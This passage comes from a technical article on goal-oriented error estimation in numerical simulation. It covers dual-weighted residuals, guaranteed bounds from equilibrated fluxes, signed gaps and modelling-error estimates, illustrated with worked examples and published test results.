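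Endtmayer and colleagues compared goal-oriented refinement with refinement for a global measure on a rectangular region with two square holes. The solution changes sharply at the eight corners of the holes. When the goal was the squared size of the whole solution, the loop refined the grid around all eight corners. When the goal combined the values at two points in the lower left with the flux through the left edge, the loop refined most heavily near those places and at the nearest corner, and hardly at all at the farthest corner.

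In the run with the global goal, the error fell in proportion to N^(−3/4) under uniform refinement, where N is the number of unknowns, and to N^(−1) under adaptive refinement. At these rates, reducing the error tenfold takes about 22 times as many unknowns with uniform refinement and ten times as many with adaptive refinement.

The same loop can refine a simulation in time by treating time as an extra dimension of the grid. In another test, one output was the average of the solution at the final moment. For that output, the loop put most of the small cells at that moment and refined the grid much less around the sharp corner of the region at earlier times.

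### When to stop the solver

Within each round, the software can stop an iterative solver once R(z̃) is, say, a hundredth of the estimated grid error, where z̃ is an adjoint solution from the same grid. This is difficult because it requires z̃ at every step.

Newton's method, the usual solver for nonlinear problems, replaces the equation with a linear approximation at the current guess and solves that for an update. Computing an adjoint at each of n steps would increase the number of linear systems to solve from n to 2n. Endtmayer and colleagues prove that R(z̃) equals the first-order change in the output from the next Newton update. The software can therefore compute one extra update instead of the adjoints, solving n + 1 linear systems in total.

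In the earlier example, u² = 1 with the guess 0.8, the residual times the adjoint solution was 0.225, and the Newton update, 0.36 / (2 × 0.8), is also 0.225.

### Several outputs without cancellation

An aircraft designer may need drag, lift and the pressure at several points from the same simulation. Solving a separate adjoint problem for each output would work, but every added output requires another solve. Summing the outputs into one goal requires only one adjoint solve, but the errors can cancel. If three outputs have errors of 1, 1 and −2, their sum has an error of zero, and the refinement loop stops even though all three outputs are wrong.

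The solution is to give each output a weight with the same sign as its error:

wᵢ = sign of (Qᵢ(u) − Qᵢ(ũ)) / |Qᵢ(ũ)|

The error in the combined goal Σ wᵢQᵢ is then the sum of the absolute relative errors. For example, if the drag coefficient is 0.0300 with an error of +0.0004, and the lift coefficient is 0.50 with an error of −0.0020, the absolute relative errors are 1.3% and 0.4%, so the combined error is 1.7%. Dividing by the output stops a large quantity from dominating a small one, but it also gives a very large weight to any output close to zero.

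The signs depend on the unknown exact outputs. In 2003, Hartmann and Houston proposed finding the signs by solving an additional problem that approximates the error. Endtmayer and colleagues instead compare the computed outputs with those of an enriched solution. If the enriched solution is no better than the original for some output, the sign may be wrong, in which case that output's error is subtracted from the total rather than added.

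### What the experiments found

Endtmayer and colleagues tested the method on Poisson's equation, −Δu = f, which describes, for example, how far an evenly loaded square membrane sags when its edges are fixed. The output was the sag at the centre, about 0.0737. They kept the simulation at polynomial degree 1 and varied the degree of the adjoint:

| Adjoint degree | Unknowns in the last simulation | Approximate unknowns in its adjoint | True error | Effectivity index | Indicator index |
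|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18 | 18 | 0.020 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 14,530 | 58,000 | 0.0000051 | 1.18 | 1.51 |
| 3 | 8,482 | 76,000 | 0.0000060 | 1.06 | 2.01 |
| 4 | 8,290 | 133,000 | 0.0000061 | 1.07 | 2.24 |

The estimate was zero with degree 1, as Galerkin orthogonality requires, so the loop stopped on the first grid, where the error was more than a quarter of the output. The other three estimators had effectivity indices between 0.98 and 1.20 on every grid.

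The adjoint column is a rough calculation based on degree k having about k² times as many unknowns as degree 1 on the same square cells. Including the adjoint's size changes the comparison, because the simulation needs fewer unknowns with the cubic adjoint than with the quadratic one, but the cubic adjoint itself is larger.

Endtmayer and colleagues did not run uniform refinement on this problem. The first three grids in these runs have the same numbers of unknowns as uniform grids, and the error fell by a factor of between four and five from each grid to the next. If the error kept falling by a factor of four with each refinement, a uniform grid would need about 20,000 unknowns to reach an error of 0.000006. Adaptive refinement needs fewer than half as many unknowns for the simulation, but more in total once the adjoint is included. For a solution as smooth as this one, the estimator is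 therefore useful mainly for estimating the size of the error.

Refinement helps more when the solution has sharp local features. Becker and colleagues simulated a cross-section of a diseased coronary artery, 5 mm across, in which a soft core lies inside tissue about 55 times as stiff. The output was the sum of the horizontal and vertical displacements, integrated over a small region relevant to plaque rupture. The initial grid of 1,242 triangles did not resolve the boundary of the core, and the error in the output was 38.3%. After two rounds of refinement, the grid had 2,079 triangles and the error was 5.2%. Dividing every triangle in the initial grid into four once would have produced 4,968 triangles.

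Four more rounds increased the number of triangles to 15,028 but reduced the error only to 3.4%. Becker and colleagues recommend stopping after two rounds, because biomechanics researchers generally accept modelling errors of up to 20%.

They show the effectivity index for the artery only as a curve, but they give figures for a related simulation of blood flowing through a narrowed artery with flexible walls. The goal combined the stress on the wall with the displacement at one point. As the grid grew from 8,561 to 55,377 unknowns, the error in the goal fell from 1.97 to 0.15 and the effectivity index rose from 0.69 to 0.74, 0.89 and then 1.47. They call these values quite satisfactory. The estimate has the right order of magnitude, but on the finest grid it was almost 50% too high, and the index was further from 1 than on the coarser grids. The indicator index rose from 1.3 to 4.5, so the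 shares increasingly cancelled each other.

A third test shows how slowly the error can fall once it is down to a few per cent. Becker and colleagues stretched a silicone sheet with five holes and a cut, taking the force needed as the output. They reconstructed the adjoint instead of solving it in an enriched space. The grid error fell from 8.3% with 9,597 unknowns to 1.6% with 86,952, but a further sevenfold increase in unknowns reduced it only to 1.1%. The mathematical model differed from the laboratory measurement by 0.5%, so the grid remained the larger source of error.

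Endtmayer and colleagues used a standard test problem, the steady flow of an incompressible fluid past a cylinder in a channel. They combined four outputs into one goal. These were the drag, the lift, the pressure difference between the front and back of the cylinder, and the squared speed at a point on the outflow boundary. From about 30,000 unknowns on, adaptive refinement gave smaller errors than uniform refinement, and at 100,000 unknowns all four errors were about ten times smaller. The effectivity index for the combined goal ranged from 0.5 to 2.5.

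The outflow speed had the smallest relative error at the start, so it contributed little to the combined goal. The loop did not refine the cells around the outflow point in the first nine rounds, and the error there stayed the same until the other errors had shrunk. Stopping early would have given a much more accurate drag estimate but no improvement in the outflow speed.

The comparison at 100,000 leaves out the enriched flow simulation that this experiment also involved, which had about four times as many unknowns. The result shows that the estimator put the cells in the right places, but not that the whole procedure took less computing time. The flow is also much simpler than the turbulent air around an aeroplane.

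### Networks that replace the grid

A physics-informed neural network represents the solution of a differential equation. It takes the coordinates of a point and returns the solution's value there, such as the temperature. Training minimizes the squared residual at a sample of points, called collocation points, plus a penalty for errors at the boundary. Since there is no grid to refine, Govoeyi and Richter use the output error estimate to choose the collocation points.

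The formula R(z) for the output error holds for any sufficiently smooth approximation, including a network. Govoeyi and Richter train a second network on the adjoint equation and use it in place of z in the formula. Both networks can have the same design. The finite element estimate was zero because the sum of two finite element functions on a grid is another function on that grid. The sum of two networks of a given size is usually not a network of that size, so training doesn't make the residual zero for every test function that such a network can represent.

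Locating the sources of the error also requires a counterpart to z − zₕ. The hidden layers of the solution network are copied and frozen, and only the outer weights are trained on the adjoint equation. Subtracting this restricted adjoint from the full one would leave the total error estimate unchanged if the solution network were perfectly trained. In practice the total changes somewhat, but the local values fluctuate much less. Training then continues with new points, drawn more often where the absolute local value is large.

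The researchers' first test used Poisson's equation on a square, with a known solution, and the output was the integral of the solution over the square. The simple estimate followed the true error closely from early in training, including when the error changed sign after about 220 passes. The version with the subtraction was less accurate early on but more accurate later. The researchers chose about 5,000 new points after 200 passes, and the output error then fell faster and further than with uniformly chosen points. The same happened when the output was the integral over a disc in the middle of a square.

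They do not adjust the training objective for the uneven sampling. This is harmless when the objective is the squared residual, because the exact solution has zero residual at every point. They propose the same sampling for the Deep Ritz method, which trains a network to minimise an energy instead. Without compensating weights, uneven sampling changes which function has the lowest energy, so more training could lead towards the wrong solution.

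Govoeyi and Richter call the simple estimator "highly heuristic" because replacing the exact adjoint with a network introduces an unknown error. The estimator omits R(z − z̃), where z is the exact adjoint and z̃ is the network's. If training failed and left z̃ close to zero, the estimate would also be close to zero, however wrong the solution was. Govoeyi and Richter could check for this in their tests because they knew the exact solutions. The estimate is also an integral over the whole region, and Endtmayer and colleagues mention that computing it from random points instead of a grid adds another substantial error.

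## When the estimate becomes a guaranteed bound

People often use "error bound" for both an estimate of the error and a guaranteed bound on it. The dual-weighted residual method gives an estimate, which has a sign but can be smaller than the true error. On the rod, for example, the four-cell adjoint gave an estimate of 1/64 when the error was 1/48. A guaranteed bound is never smaller than the size of the error, but it has no sign and may be much larger than the error. An engineer needs the guaranteed bound to show that a stress stays below a legal limit, but the estimate is more useful for getting the most accurate value. There are related bounds on the energy-norm error from simplifying a material and on a neural network's output over a whole set of inputs.

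### The product of two error norms

For a linear output of a finite element simulation, the output error equals B(e, z − zₕ), which combines the error in the solution with the error in the adjoint. In a symmetric problem such as heat conduction, B behaves like a dot product. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality states that the dot product of two vectors is at most the product of their lengths, so

|Q(u) − Q(uₕ)| = |B(e, z − zₕ)| ≤ ‖e‖ ‖z − zₕ‖

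where both norms are energy norms. This is the product bound.

The bound can be much larger than the output error because a norm measures an error's size but not its location. Suppose the errors in the solution and the adjoint are the vectors (1, 0.01) and (0.01, 1). Their dot product is 0.02, but the product of their lengths is about 1, which is fifty times larger. This happens in simulations when the solution is inaccurate in one place and the adjoint is inaccurate in another.

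The rod shows both extremes:

| Output of the one-point solution | True error | Product of the two norms |
|---|---|---|
| Average temperature | 0.0208 | 0.0208 |
| Temperature a quarter of the way along | 0.0313 | 0.0510 |
| Left-half average minus right-half average | 0 | 0.0417 |

For the average temperature, the solution and the adjoint are the same parabola, so their errors match everywhere and the inequality becomes an equality. For the difference between the two halves, the contributions to the output error cancel, but the norms don't account for this cancellation.

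When the exact solution is unknown, each norm needs its own computable upper bound. Classical residual estimators provide one only up to an unknown constant that depends on the cell shapes.

### Equilibrated fluxes

The exact heat flow in the rod is −u′. The equation −u″ = 1 means that this flow increases by 1 per unit of length, which is the rate at which heat enters. An equilibrated flux is any heat flow p that satisfies the same balance, p′ = 1. For the rod, these flows are p = x − ½ + c, where the constant c determines how much of the heat leaves through each end and is 0 for the exact flow.

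For any equilibrated flux, the Prager–Synge identity states that

∫(p + uₕ′)² dx = ∫(p + u′)² dx + ‖u − uₕ‖²

The left side contains only p and the computed solution, so the software can calculate it. The first term on the right can't be negative, so the left side is an upper bound on the squared error, and the bound contains no unknown constant. The identity is Pythagoras' theorem for functions. The cross term vanishes because p + u′ is constant along the rod and the slope of the error integrates to zero.

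A poor flux makes the bound larger, but the bound still always holds. With c = 0, the left side is 1/48, which is exactly the squared error. With c = 0.1, it is 1/48 + 0.01, so the bound on the error rises from 0.144 to 0.176.

In two or three dimensions, a flux can rarely balance a general heat source exactly at every point. *A posteriori error estimation for coarse or distorted meshes* (Chouly, Duprez and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses a flux that balances the heat on average in each cell. The paper adds a term for the remaining imbalance, multiplied by the cell's diameter divided by π. This factor is valid for every convex cell, however thin. The term is small, but leaving it out can invalidate the bound. In one run it made up about 2% of the total, and without it the result would have been 0.054508, below the true error of 0.054514.

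One way to find such a flux is to solve a second system over the whole grid, which took about eight times as long as the simulation on a grid of 32,768 triangles. Another is to solve a small problem around each grid point, with at most 43 unknowns in the reported tests. Each small problem around an interior point has a solution because the finite element equations already balance the heat for the tent function centred on that point. Doing the same for the adjoint problem gives the second factor of the product bound.

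In eight tests, the output was the average of the solution over a small square. The product bound was 2.5 to 2.9 times the true error in seven of them and 4.7 times in the eighth, where every triangle was stretched to about 16 times its width. A single almost flat triangle among 2,048 raised the ratio only from 2.53 to 2.62.

Estimators without a guarantee can underestimate the error where the grid is too coarse. Chouly and colleagues also measured the energy-norm error for a solution with a boundary layer much thinner than the cells. A common estimator, which compares the computed slopes with a smoothed version of them, gave 41% of the true error. The equilibrated bound was 2.4 times the true error, but an engineer could still tell from it that the solution was poor.

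Chouly and colleagues prove the guarantee only for diffusion problems, such as heat conduction, in which the conductivity is constant within each cell. They list elasticity, waves and eddy currents as further work. They also assume that the solver solves the grid equations exactly and that the computed solution matches the boundary values exactly. Software can check the heat balance of the flux after the run, but that check doesn't detect an error in the boundary values.

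*Signed QoI Gaps for Goal-Oriented Error Estimation* (Zhang, 2026) obtains a constant of one for diffusion with a reaction term, which can represent a chemical breaking down in proportion to its concentration. When wind or a current also carries the chemical, the problem is no longer symmetric. The error is then at most the product times a constant that the theory doesn't specify, so the product alone is not a guaranteed bound.

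### The saturation assumption

A dual-weighted residual estimate can also bound the error if the enriched solution is definitely better than the original one. Write u⁺ for the enriched solution. The saturation assumption is that, for some number b below 1,

|Q(u) − Q(u⁺)| ≤ b |Q(u) − Q(uₕ)|

In a linear problem, where the estimate is Q(u⁺) − Q(uₕ), the true error is at most the size of this estimate plus the error that remains in the enriched output. That remaining error is at most b times the true error. Rearranging gives

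|Q(u) − Q(uₕ)| ≤ |estimate| / (1 − b)

For the average temperature of the rod, moving from two cells to four reduces the error to a quarter, so b = 1/4. Dividing the estimate of 1/64 by 3/4 gives 1/48, the true error. But calculating b required the exact output. Suppose instead that the exact output is 10, the computed output is 8 and the enriched output is 8.02. The estimate is 0.02 and the true error is 2. The assumption still holds, with b = 0.99, but the engineer would have to know to multiply the estimate by 100. If the enriched output were also 8, the assumption would fail and the estimate would be zero.

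Zhang's tests include a problem of this kind, Kellogg's problem, on a square divided into quadrants with a conductivity of about 161 in two opposite quadrants and 1 in the others. The solution changes so abruptly at the centre that higher-degree polynomials hardly improve the fit. An estimate with a quadratic adjoint was only 22% of the output error. In effect b was 0.78, so the estimate had to be multiplied by about 4.5 to match the error.

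Granzow, Bond and colleagues (2025), in *A Note on the Reliability of Goal-Oriented Error Estimates*, know of no general way to verify saturation for nonlinear outputs. They cite proofs that it holds for particular problems, as well as examples where it fails.

Chouly and colleagues discuss a similar weakness in the Bank–Weiser estimator, an energy-norm method whose reliability depends on saturation. It was the most accurate estimator on their regular grids, but on an L-shaped region it fell below the true error on all four grids, by up to 0.65%. A user could not have detected this from the computed results. They conclude that saturation fails there, but the underestimate alone doesn't prove it, because saturation guarantees only that the true error is at most the estimate times a constant larger than one.

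### Nonlinear outputs

For some nonlinear outputs, the remainder that most software leaves out is the entire error.

For the rod, the output Q(u) = ∫(u′)² dx is the squared energy norm of the solution. Its exact value is 1/12 and the one-point solution gives 1/16, so the error is 1/48. The derivative of Q at uₕ is 2B(uₕ, v), so the exact adjoint solution is z = 2uₕ. Because z is in the finite element space, Galerkin orthogonality makes the estimate R(z) zero. Solving the adjoint problem in an enriched space doesn't help, because the adjoint solution is already exact. The whole error comes from the neglected remainder, ∫(u′ − uₕ′)² dx = 1/48.

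Granzow and colleagues prove that the same happens for any smooth function of B(u, u) when B is symmetric, including the strain energy of an elastic body. They call an estimate reliable if some fixed constant times the estimate is always at least as large as the error, which is impossible when the estimate is zero but the error is not.

They tested the result on a square with a square hole, where the output was about 670. On the coarser grid with the simplest elements, the error was 45.9 but the estimate was about 0.00000000006. The estimate was zero, up to the solver's precision, in all ten combinations of grid and polynomial degree, including those with a fourth-degree adjoint.

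If the software calculates the remainder from the enriched solution, the full estimate again equals Q(u⁺) − Q(uₕ), which is 1/64 for the rod with four cells. The estimate is then reliable under the saturation assumption, but the software must solve the enriched forward problem. The Becker–Rannacher identity also gives 1/64 if the software computes the second adjoint at the enriched solution instead of at uₕ. Granzow and colleagues suggest studying this variant, since their proof covers only adjoints computed at uₕ.

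Engineers rarely run a simulation only to find its total energy, but energy may be one of several outputs in a combined goal. An estimator that ignores the remainder would then estimate the error in the energy as zero, however large it was. Granzow and colleagues also found poor estimates for energies integrated over only part of a region, where the proof doesn't strictly apply.

### Zhang's signed gap

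Comparing two values of the same output can show how large the error is, even if neither is known to be more accurate. Zhang computes both values from the same solution and adjoint solution, along with a separately computed flux for each solution.

The first value, Q₀, is the corrected output Q(uₕ) + R(zₕ), and it uses only the solution and the adjoint. The second value, Q₁, replaces their slopes with the separate fluxes and adds two corrections that are zero for the exact solution. Write τ for the flux of the original problem and ρ for that of the adjoint problem. For the rod, Zhang's formula for the difference is

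Q₁ − Q₀ = ∫(τ + uₕ′)(ρ + zₕ′) dx

Each bracket is the mismatch between a flux and the heat flow implied by the corresponding slope. In two or three dimensions, the formula takes the dot product of the mismatches and divides it by the conductivity, and a wind adds a term to the adjoint's mismatch. The formula is exact for approximations from any method.

Zhang calls this difference the signed gap. It uses the same mismatches as the product bound but multiplies them point by point before integrating, so it preserves their positions and signs. If the exact output lies between Q₀ and Q₁, the size of the gap is the sum of the two errors, which is between one and two times the larger error. If Q₀ and Q₁ are both too high or both too low, the size of the gap is only the difference between their errors.

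On the rod, with the average temperature as the output, suppose that each flux is wrong by a constant. The exact output is 0.0833.

| Errors in the two fluxes | Q₀ | Q₁ | Gap | Larger error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 and 0.1 | 0.0625 | 0.0933 | 0.0308 | 0.0208 |
| 0.1 and −0.1 | 0.0625 | 0.0733 | 0.0108 | 0.0208 |

In the first row, the exact output is between the two values and the gap is larger than either error. In the second row, both values are too low and the gap is about half the larger error. The product bound is 0.0308 in both rows, so it remains valid in the second.

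Zhang tested the gap on six problems with grids of more than 200,000 points. These are the results for three of them on the final grid:

| Problem | Larger error | Gap | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Load and output in opposite corners of a square | 0.00000023 | 0.00000033 | 0.0000042 |
| Strong wind with thin boundary layers | 0.00000044 | 0.00000075 | 0.000093 |
| Flow through one side of an L-shaped region | 0.0000040 | 0.0000063 | 0.000013 |

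In all six tests, the gap was 1.08 to 1.72 times the larger error. The product was 3 to 295 times the error in Q₀, with the highest ratio in the wind problem. The large ratios show how pessimistic the product can be, but they don't make it a guaranteed bound, because the theory for the method Zhang used in these tests guarantees the product only up to an unspecified constant.

Both the gap and the product are inversely proportional to the number of grid points. In the wind problem, refining the grid until the product meets a tolerance would take about 123 times as many grid points as refining it until the gap does.

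Zhang also compared the gap with the dual-weighted residual estimate. In the first two problems in the table, an estimate with a quadratic adjoint matched the error in Q₀ almost exactly, while the gap was about twice that error. In Kellogg's problem, the same kind of estimate was only 22% of the error, and the gap was 1.84 times the error. The gap is therefore less accurate than the estimate when enrichment works well, but it doesn't depend on enrichment.

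### When the gap misleads

The gap between the two values understates the error whenever both are wrong by nearly the same amount in the same direction. On two of the 33 grids in the wind problem, the gap was less than half the larger error. The computation doesn't show whether the exact output lies between the two values.

The gap also fails if the software gets the flux by differentiating the computed solution. The mismatch is then zero everywhere, so the gap is zero however large the error is. The flux has to come from a separate calculation, but it doesn't have to be more accurate than the slopes.

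A dominant reaction term causes the same error in Q₀ and Q₁, so the error cancels when one is subtracted from the other. The signed gap doesn't detect it because the gap compares fluxes with slopes, and the reaction isn't part of that relationship. Zhang increased the reaction coefficient from 1 to 100 million on grids of about 3,000 points. At the highest value, both errors were 0.83, while the gap was 0.00022. The error was small relative to the output, which was roughly half a million, but it was almost 4,000 times the gap. Refinement with a tolerance of 0.001 on the gap would have stopped despite this larger error.

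For such problems Zhang adds a third value, Q₂, which uses only the two fluxes. At the highest reaction coefficient, its error was also 0.00022, and its difference from Q₀ matched the error in Q₀ to within 0.03%. But Q₂ is inaccurate when wind dominates. With a reaction coefficient of 10, its difference from Q₀ was 255 times the error in Q₀. The engineer therefore has to choose which value to compare with Q₀ based on the relative strengths of wind, diffusion and reaction.

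### Refining, stopping and certifying

Zhang refines the grid using each cell's contribution to the product. Each cell's indicator adds its forward and adjoint errors, weighted so that both problems count equally. Multiplying the two errors within each cell would work poorly for the problem with the load and the output in opposite corners, because few cells have a large error in both problems and almost every product would be close to zero. Each cell's share of a dual-weighted residual estimate is also suitable for guiding refinement.

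An engineer can use the signed gap to decide when to stop, or the dual-weighted residual estimate if enrichment clearly improves the solution. Zhang recommends reporting both values and their midpoint, because the computation doesn't show which value is better. The midpoint was more accurate than either value in five of the six problems on the final grid.

Certifying a result requires a guaranteed bound, and usually a finer grid than accuracy alone would require. Suppose the average in the tests by Chouly and colleagues has to be correct to within 0.002. With 2,048 triangles, the true error was 0.0018 but the bound was 0.0045. With 8,192 triangles, the bound was 0.0011. The coarser grid was accurate enough, but an engineer who doesn't know the exact answer would need the finer one to prove that the result is within the tolerance.

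## Output error caused by using a simpler model

The estimates so far compare a computed solution with the exact solution of the same equations, so they miss modelling error. To estimate it, an engineer keeps the detailed equations as a reference and substitutes the simplified model's solution into them. This takes much less work than solving the detailed equations.

The fine model is the detailed reference, and the surrogate is the simplified model. In this section, u and z are the solution and adjoint solution of the fine model, and u₀ and z₀ are those of the surrogate.

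### The surrogate's residual in the fine equations

The fine model requires B(u; v) = F(v) for every test function v, and the surrogate requires B₀(u₀; v) = F(v). The fine residual of the surrogate's solution is therefore

R(v) = F(v) − B(u₀; v) = B₀(u₀; v) − B(u₀; v)

The residual is the difference between the two models, evaluated at the surrogate solution, which the engineer already has. For example, Oden and Prudhomme use the Navier–Stokes equations as the fine model of a slow viscous flow and the Stokes equations as the surrogate. The Stokes equations omit the term that describes how the fluid carries its own momentum. The residual is that term with its sign reversed, computed from the Stokes velocity.

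Suppose the right half of the heated rod conducts heat twice as well as the left half, so the fine equation is −(ku′)′ = 1 with k = 1 on the left and k = 2 on the right. The surrogate uses k = 1 everywhere, and its exact solution is the parabola u₀ = x(1 − x)/2. The residual is ∫(1 − k)u₀′v′ dx. The left half contributes nothing to it because the two models agree there. The average temperature is 0.0833 in the surrogate and 0.0573 in the fine model, so the output error is −0.0260.

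### The modelling-error theorem

Oden and Prudhomme's 2002 theorem states that

Q(u) − Q(u₀) = R(z₀) + ½R(z − z₀) + ½R*(u − u₀) + remainder

The adjoint residual R* is what remains after substituting u₀ and z₀ into the fine model's adjoint equation. The Becker–Rannacher identity for grids is the special case in which the first term is zero, and its proof uses the same Lagrangian and trapezoidal rule.

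| Term | What it contains | What it requires | Value for the rod |
|---|---|---|---|
| R(z₀) | Fine residual weighted by the surrogate's adjoint | Only the surrogate's two solutions and the fine equations | −0.0417 |
| ½R(z − z₀) | Fine residual weighted by the error in that adjoint | The fine adjoint, or an estimate of its difference from z₀ | +0.0078 |
| ½R*(u − u₀) | Adjoint residual weighted by the error in the solution | The fine solution, or an estimate of its difference from u₀ | +0.0078 |
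| Remainder | Terms cubic in the two errors | Both fine solutions | 0 |

The remainder is zero for the rod because the equation and the output are both linear. The other three terms add up to −0.0260, the true error.

In a finite element simulation, Galerkin orthogonality makes the first term zero when the adjoint is computed on the same grid. The surrogate's solver makes only the surrogate's residual zero, so the fine model's residual weighted by z₀, R(z₀), is generally nonzero. R(z₀) alone can still be an inaccurate estimate of the error; for the rod, its effectivity index is 1.6.

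As with grids, the version with the two half terms has a smaller remainder than R(z) alone, but Oden and Prudhomme warn that it may not be more accurate in practice. That version needs estimates of u − u₀ and z − z₀, which add their own errors.

### When the surrogate's adjoint misleads

The surrogate's adjoint, z₀, describes how a residual would affect the output if the surrogate were correct. If the simplification removes a connection between two parts of a system, z₀ gives no weight to errors that affect the output through that connection.

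Suppose an upstream tank contains u₁ = 2 units of a pollutant, and a downstream tank contains u₂ = u₁ + 1 units. The output is the downstream amount, which is 3. To avoid modelling the upstream tank, an engineer assumes that u₁ is always 1, so the surrogate gives u₂ = 1 + 1 = 2, and the output error is 1.

Putting the surrogate's values into the fine equations leaves a residual of 1 in the upstream equation and 0 in the downstream one. The fine adjoint gives each equation a weight of 1, so the estimate is 1, which is correct. In the surrogate, the downstream amount doesn't depend on the upstream equation, so the surrogate's adjoint gives the upstream equation a weight of 0 and the downstream one a weight of 1, and the estimate is 0.

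The engineer can detect this problem without solving the fine model by putting the surrogate's adjoint, z₀, into the fine adjoint equations. This leaves a residual of 1, so z₀ is wrong. The residual alone doesn't determine the effect on the output estimate, which also depends on the solution's error.

*Goal-oriented modelling-error estimation for hierarchical models of a different type* (Cnossen, 2007) compares the two adjoints for substances that a flow carries along while they spread out. The surrogate omits the spreading. Weighting the residual by the surrogate's adjoint gave poorer estimates than using the fine adjoint, although the estimates improved as the spreading weakened and the models became more alike. Cnossen still considers the surrogate's adjoint essential for saving time, because solving the fine adjoint problem takes as much computation as solving the fine model.

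Omitting the spreading also changes which boundary conditions the equations need. The fine model can have a prescribed concentration at both ends of a channel, but a surrogate with only a steady wind can have one only at the upwind end. The surrogate's solution may therefore violate the fine model's condition at the downwind end. Cnossen found that the estimate has to include this boundary residual. The residual can matter even when the spreading is very weak, because the fine solution then changes abruptly in a thin layer beside the boundary.

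### Upper and lower bounds for a composite material

For linear elastic materials, Oden and Prudhomme bound the part of the error that R(z₀) leaves out, without solving the fine model. That part is B(e, ε), where e = u − u₀ and ε = z − z₀. B is symmetric in this problem, so the parallelogram identity applies:

B(e, ε) = ¼‖e + ε‖² − ¼‖e − ε‖²

The same rule for ordinary numbers gives 3 × 2 = ¼(3 + 2)² − ¼(3 − 2)². If the engineer has upper and lower bounds on the norms of e + ε and e − ε, the largest possible first term minus the smallest possible second term gives an upper bound on B(e, ε). The smallest possible first term minus the largest possible second term gives a lower bound. Oden and Prudhomme first multiply e by a scaling factor and divide ε by it, which leaves B(e, ε) unchanged but keeps one error from dominating both norms.

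The upper bound on each norm comes from the mismatch between the two materials' stiffnesses, multiplied by the slopes of u₀ and z₀. Dividing the residual for any trial function by that function's energy norm gives a valid lower bound. The trial function used is the combination of u₀ and z₀ that gives the largest lower bound.

For the average temperature of the rod, the solution and the adjoint are the same function, so e = ε and the second norm is zero. The bounds place B(e, ε) between 0.0139 and 0.0208, and its true value is 0.0156. Adding R(z₀) = −0.0417 gives an output error between −0.0278 and −0.0208, and the true error is −0.0260. Unlike the product bound for grids, these bounds show that the surrogate's average is too high.

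The calculation needs the stiffness of the fine material at every point, but not the fine solution. It also assumes that u₀ and z₀ solve the surrogate's equations exactly, so the engineer has to make the grid error small first. In many two- and three-dimensional tests where the fine solution was accurately known, the effectivity index was typically near 1.0 or 1.1.

Oden and Prudhomme illustrate the method with their composite of glass beads in epoxy. The specimen has a single layer of beads averaging 0.8 mm in diameter and is under a compressive load. The output is one component of the stress, averaged over a single bead. The surrogate is again a uniform material.

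### Using the fine model only where it matters

The error estimate can guide the choice of model just as it guides grid refinement. For the composite, the procedure starts with an accurate solution of the uniform material. The software then chooses a small region around the bead of interest, restores the individual beads and epoxy there, and solves the detailed equations in that region, using the uniform-material solution for the boundary conditions. If the estimated error is still above the tolerance, the software enlarges the region and repeats the calculation.

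The modelling error in the bead's average stress was 17.0%, 9.05% and 2.1% for three successively larger regions. The first region already contained the bead, so most of the 17.0% error came from ignoring the detail of the surrounding material.

Oden, Prudhomme and colleagues, in *Multi-Scale Modeling of Physical Phenomena*, generalize this procedure into a family of methods called Goals algorithms. The software divides the fine model's region into parts and at first uses the detailed equations only in the parts that contain the output. After each round, it computes how much each remaining part contributes to a bound on the residual. It then extends the detailed equations to the parts whose contributions exceed a chosen fraction of the largest contribution.

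A local Goals algorithm solves only inside the detailed region and keeps the original surrogate solution outside it. A global one solves the mixed model over the whole domain, so changes inside the detailed region can affect the solution outside it. The global version takes more computation per round, but Oden and colleagues expect it to need fewer rounds.

After a round, the software can estimate the remaining error by re-estimating the original surrogate's error with the new, more accurate adjoint and subtracting the change in output so far. Suppose the original surrogate's output was 10, its error estimated with the new adjoint is 2, and the mixed model's output is 11.5. The estimated remaining error is then 2 − (11.5 − 10) = 0.5.

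Sometimes the two models describe the same object in different ways. The fine model might calculate the position of every atom in a crystal, while the surrogate treats the crystal as a continuous solid. The engineer can't put the surrogate's solution directly into the atomic equations, so they have to define a map that converts it into atomic positions. The estimate then measures the error in the converted solution, and that error depends on both the surrogate and the map.

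### Estimating the fine solution with one linear solve

If R(z₀) is too inaccurate and no sharp bounds are available, the engineer can estimate u − u₀ from the fine equations themselves. Jha and Oden (2022), in *Goal-oriented a-posteriori estimation of model error as an aid to parameter estimation*, do this by finding a correction ê that satisfies

B′(u₀; ê, v) = R(v) for every v

Here B′ is the derivative of the fine equations at the surrogate's solution. Solving for ê is one step of Newton's method on the fine model, starting from u₀. The equation for ê is linear even if the fine model isn't, but it is as large as the fine model. Jha and Oden note that estimating the output error this way still requires solving "a version of the fine problem".

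The first test is a heat-like problem on a square, and the output is the average of the solution u. In the fine model, the conductivity increases with u, and a loss term 10u removes heat. The surrogate has a constant conductivity and no loss term.

| Calculation | Output error |
|---|---|
| True error from solving both models | −0.219 |
| Residual weighted by the exact fine adjoint | −0.207 |
| The same with second-order terms added | −0.225 |
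| Average of the correction ê | −0.213 |

The surrogate's output was 0.336, almost three times the fine model's 0.116, so an estimate within 3% of the error is surprisingly good. The estimate is probably this accurate because the loss term causes most of the difference between the models. That term is linear, so one Newton step accounts for it almost completely.

The estimate was less accurate in the second test, where the fine model described a growing tumour with a nonlinear equation and the surrogate was linear. The true output error was −0.084 and the estimate was −0.097. Jha and Oden report the discrepancy as 1.2% of the fine model's output, but it is 15% of the true error.

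### The fine model is not reality

The theorem gives the surrogate's error relative to the fine model, not relative to reality. Suppose the fine model predicts a stress of 100, the surrogate predicts 90 and the real stress is 85. A perfect estimate of the modelling error is then +10, and adding it to the surrogate's prediction gives 100, which is further from the real stress than the original 90.

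Jha and Oden use their estimates to calibrate a fine model, and their results show that agreement between two models can prove little. They assume engineers have enough measurements to set the surrogate's parameters but not the fine model's, so they treat the surrogate's output as data and look for fine-model parameters that reproduce it. In the heat-like problem, they reduced the difference between the outputs from 0.219 to 0.0013 by changing the conductivity from 0.25 to 0.118 and the loss coefficient from 10 to 2.628.

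A single output can't determine two parameters, so other pairs would match it equally well. The calibration also relies on prior assumptions about which parameter values are plausible. If the surrogate's output is wrong, the calibrated fine model will reproduce the mistake, and the estimated modelling error will be almost zero.

### Output bounds for reduced-basis models

A reduced-order model keeps the fine model's equations but allows only solutions of a restricted form. In a reduced-basis method, the engineer runs the fine model for a few parameter values, such as different conductivities, and stores the solutions. For a new value, the software approximates the solution as a weighted sum of the stored ones, so it solves for perhaps 20 weights instead of a million unknowns.

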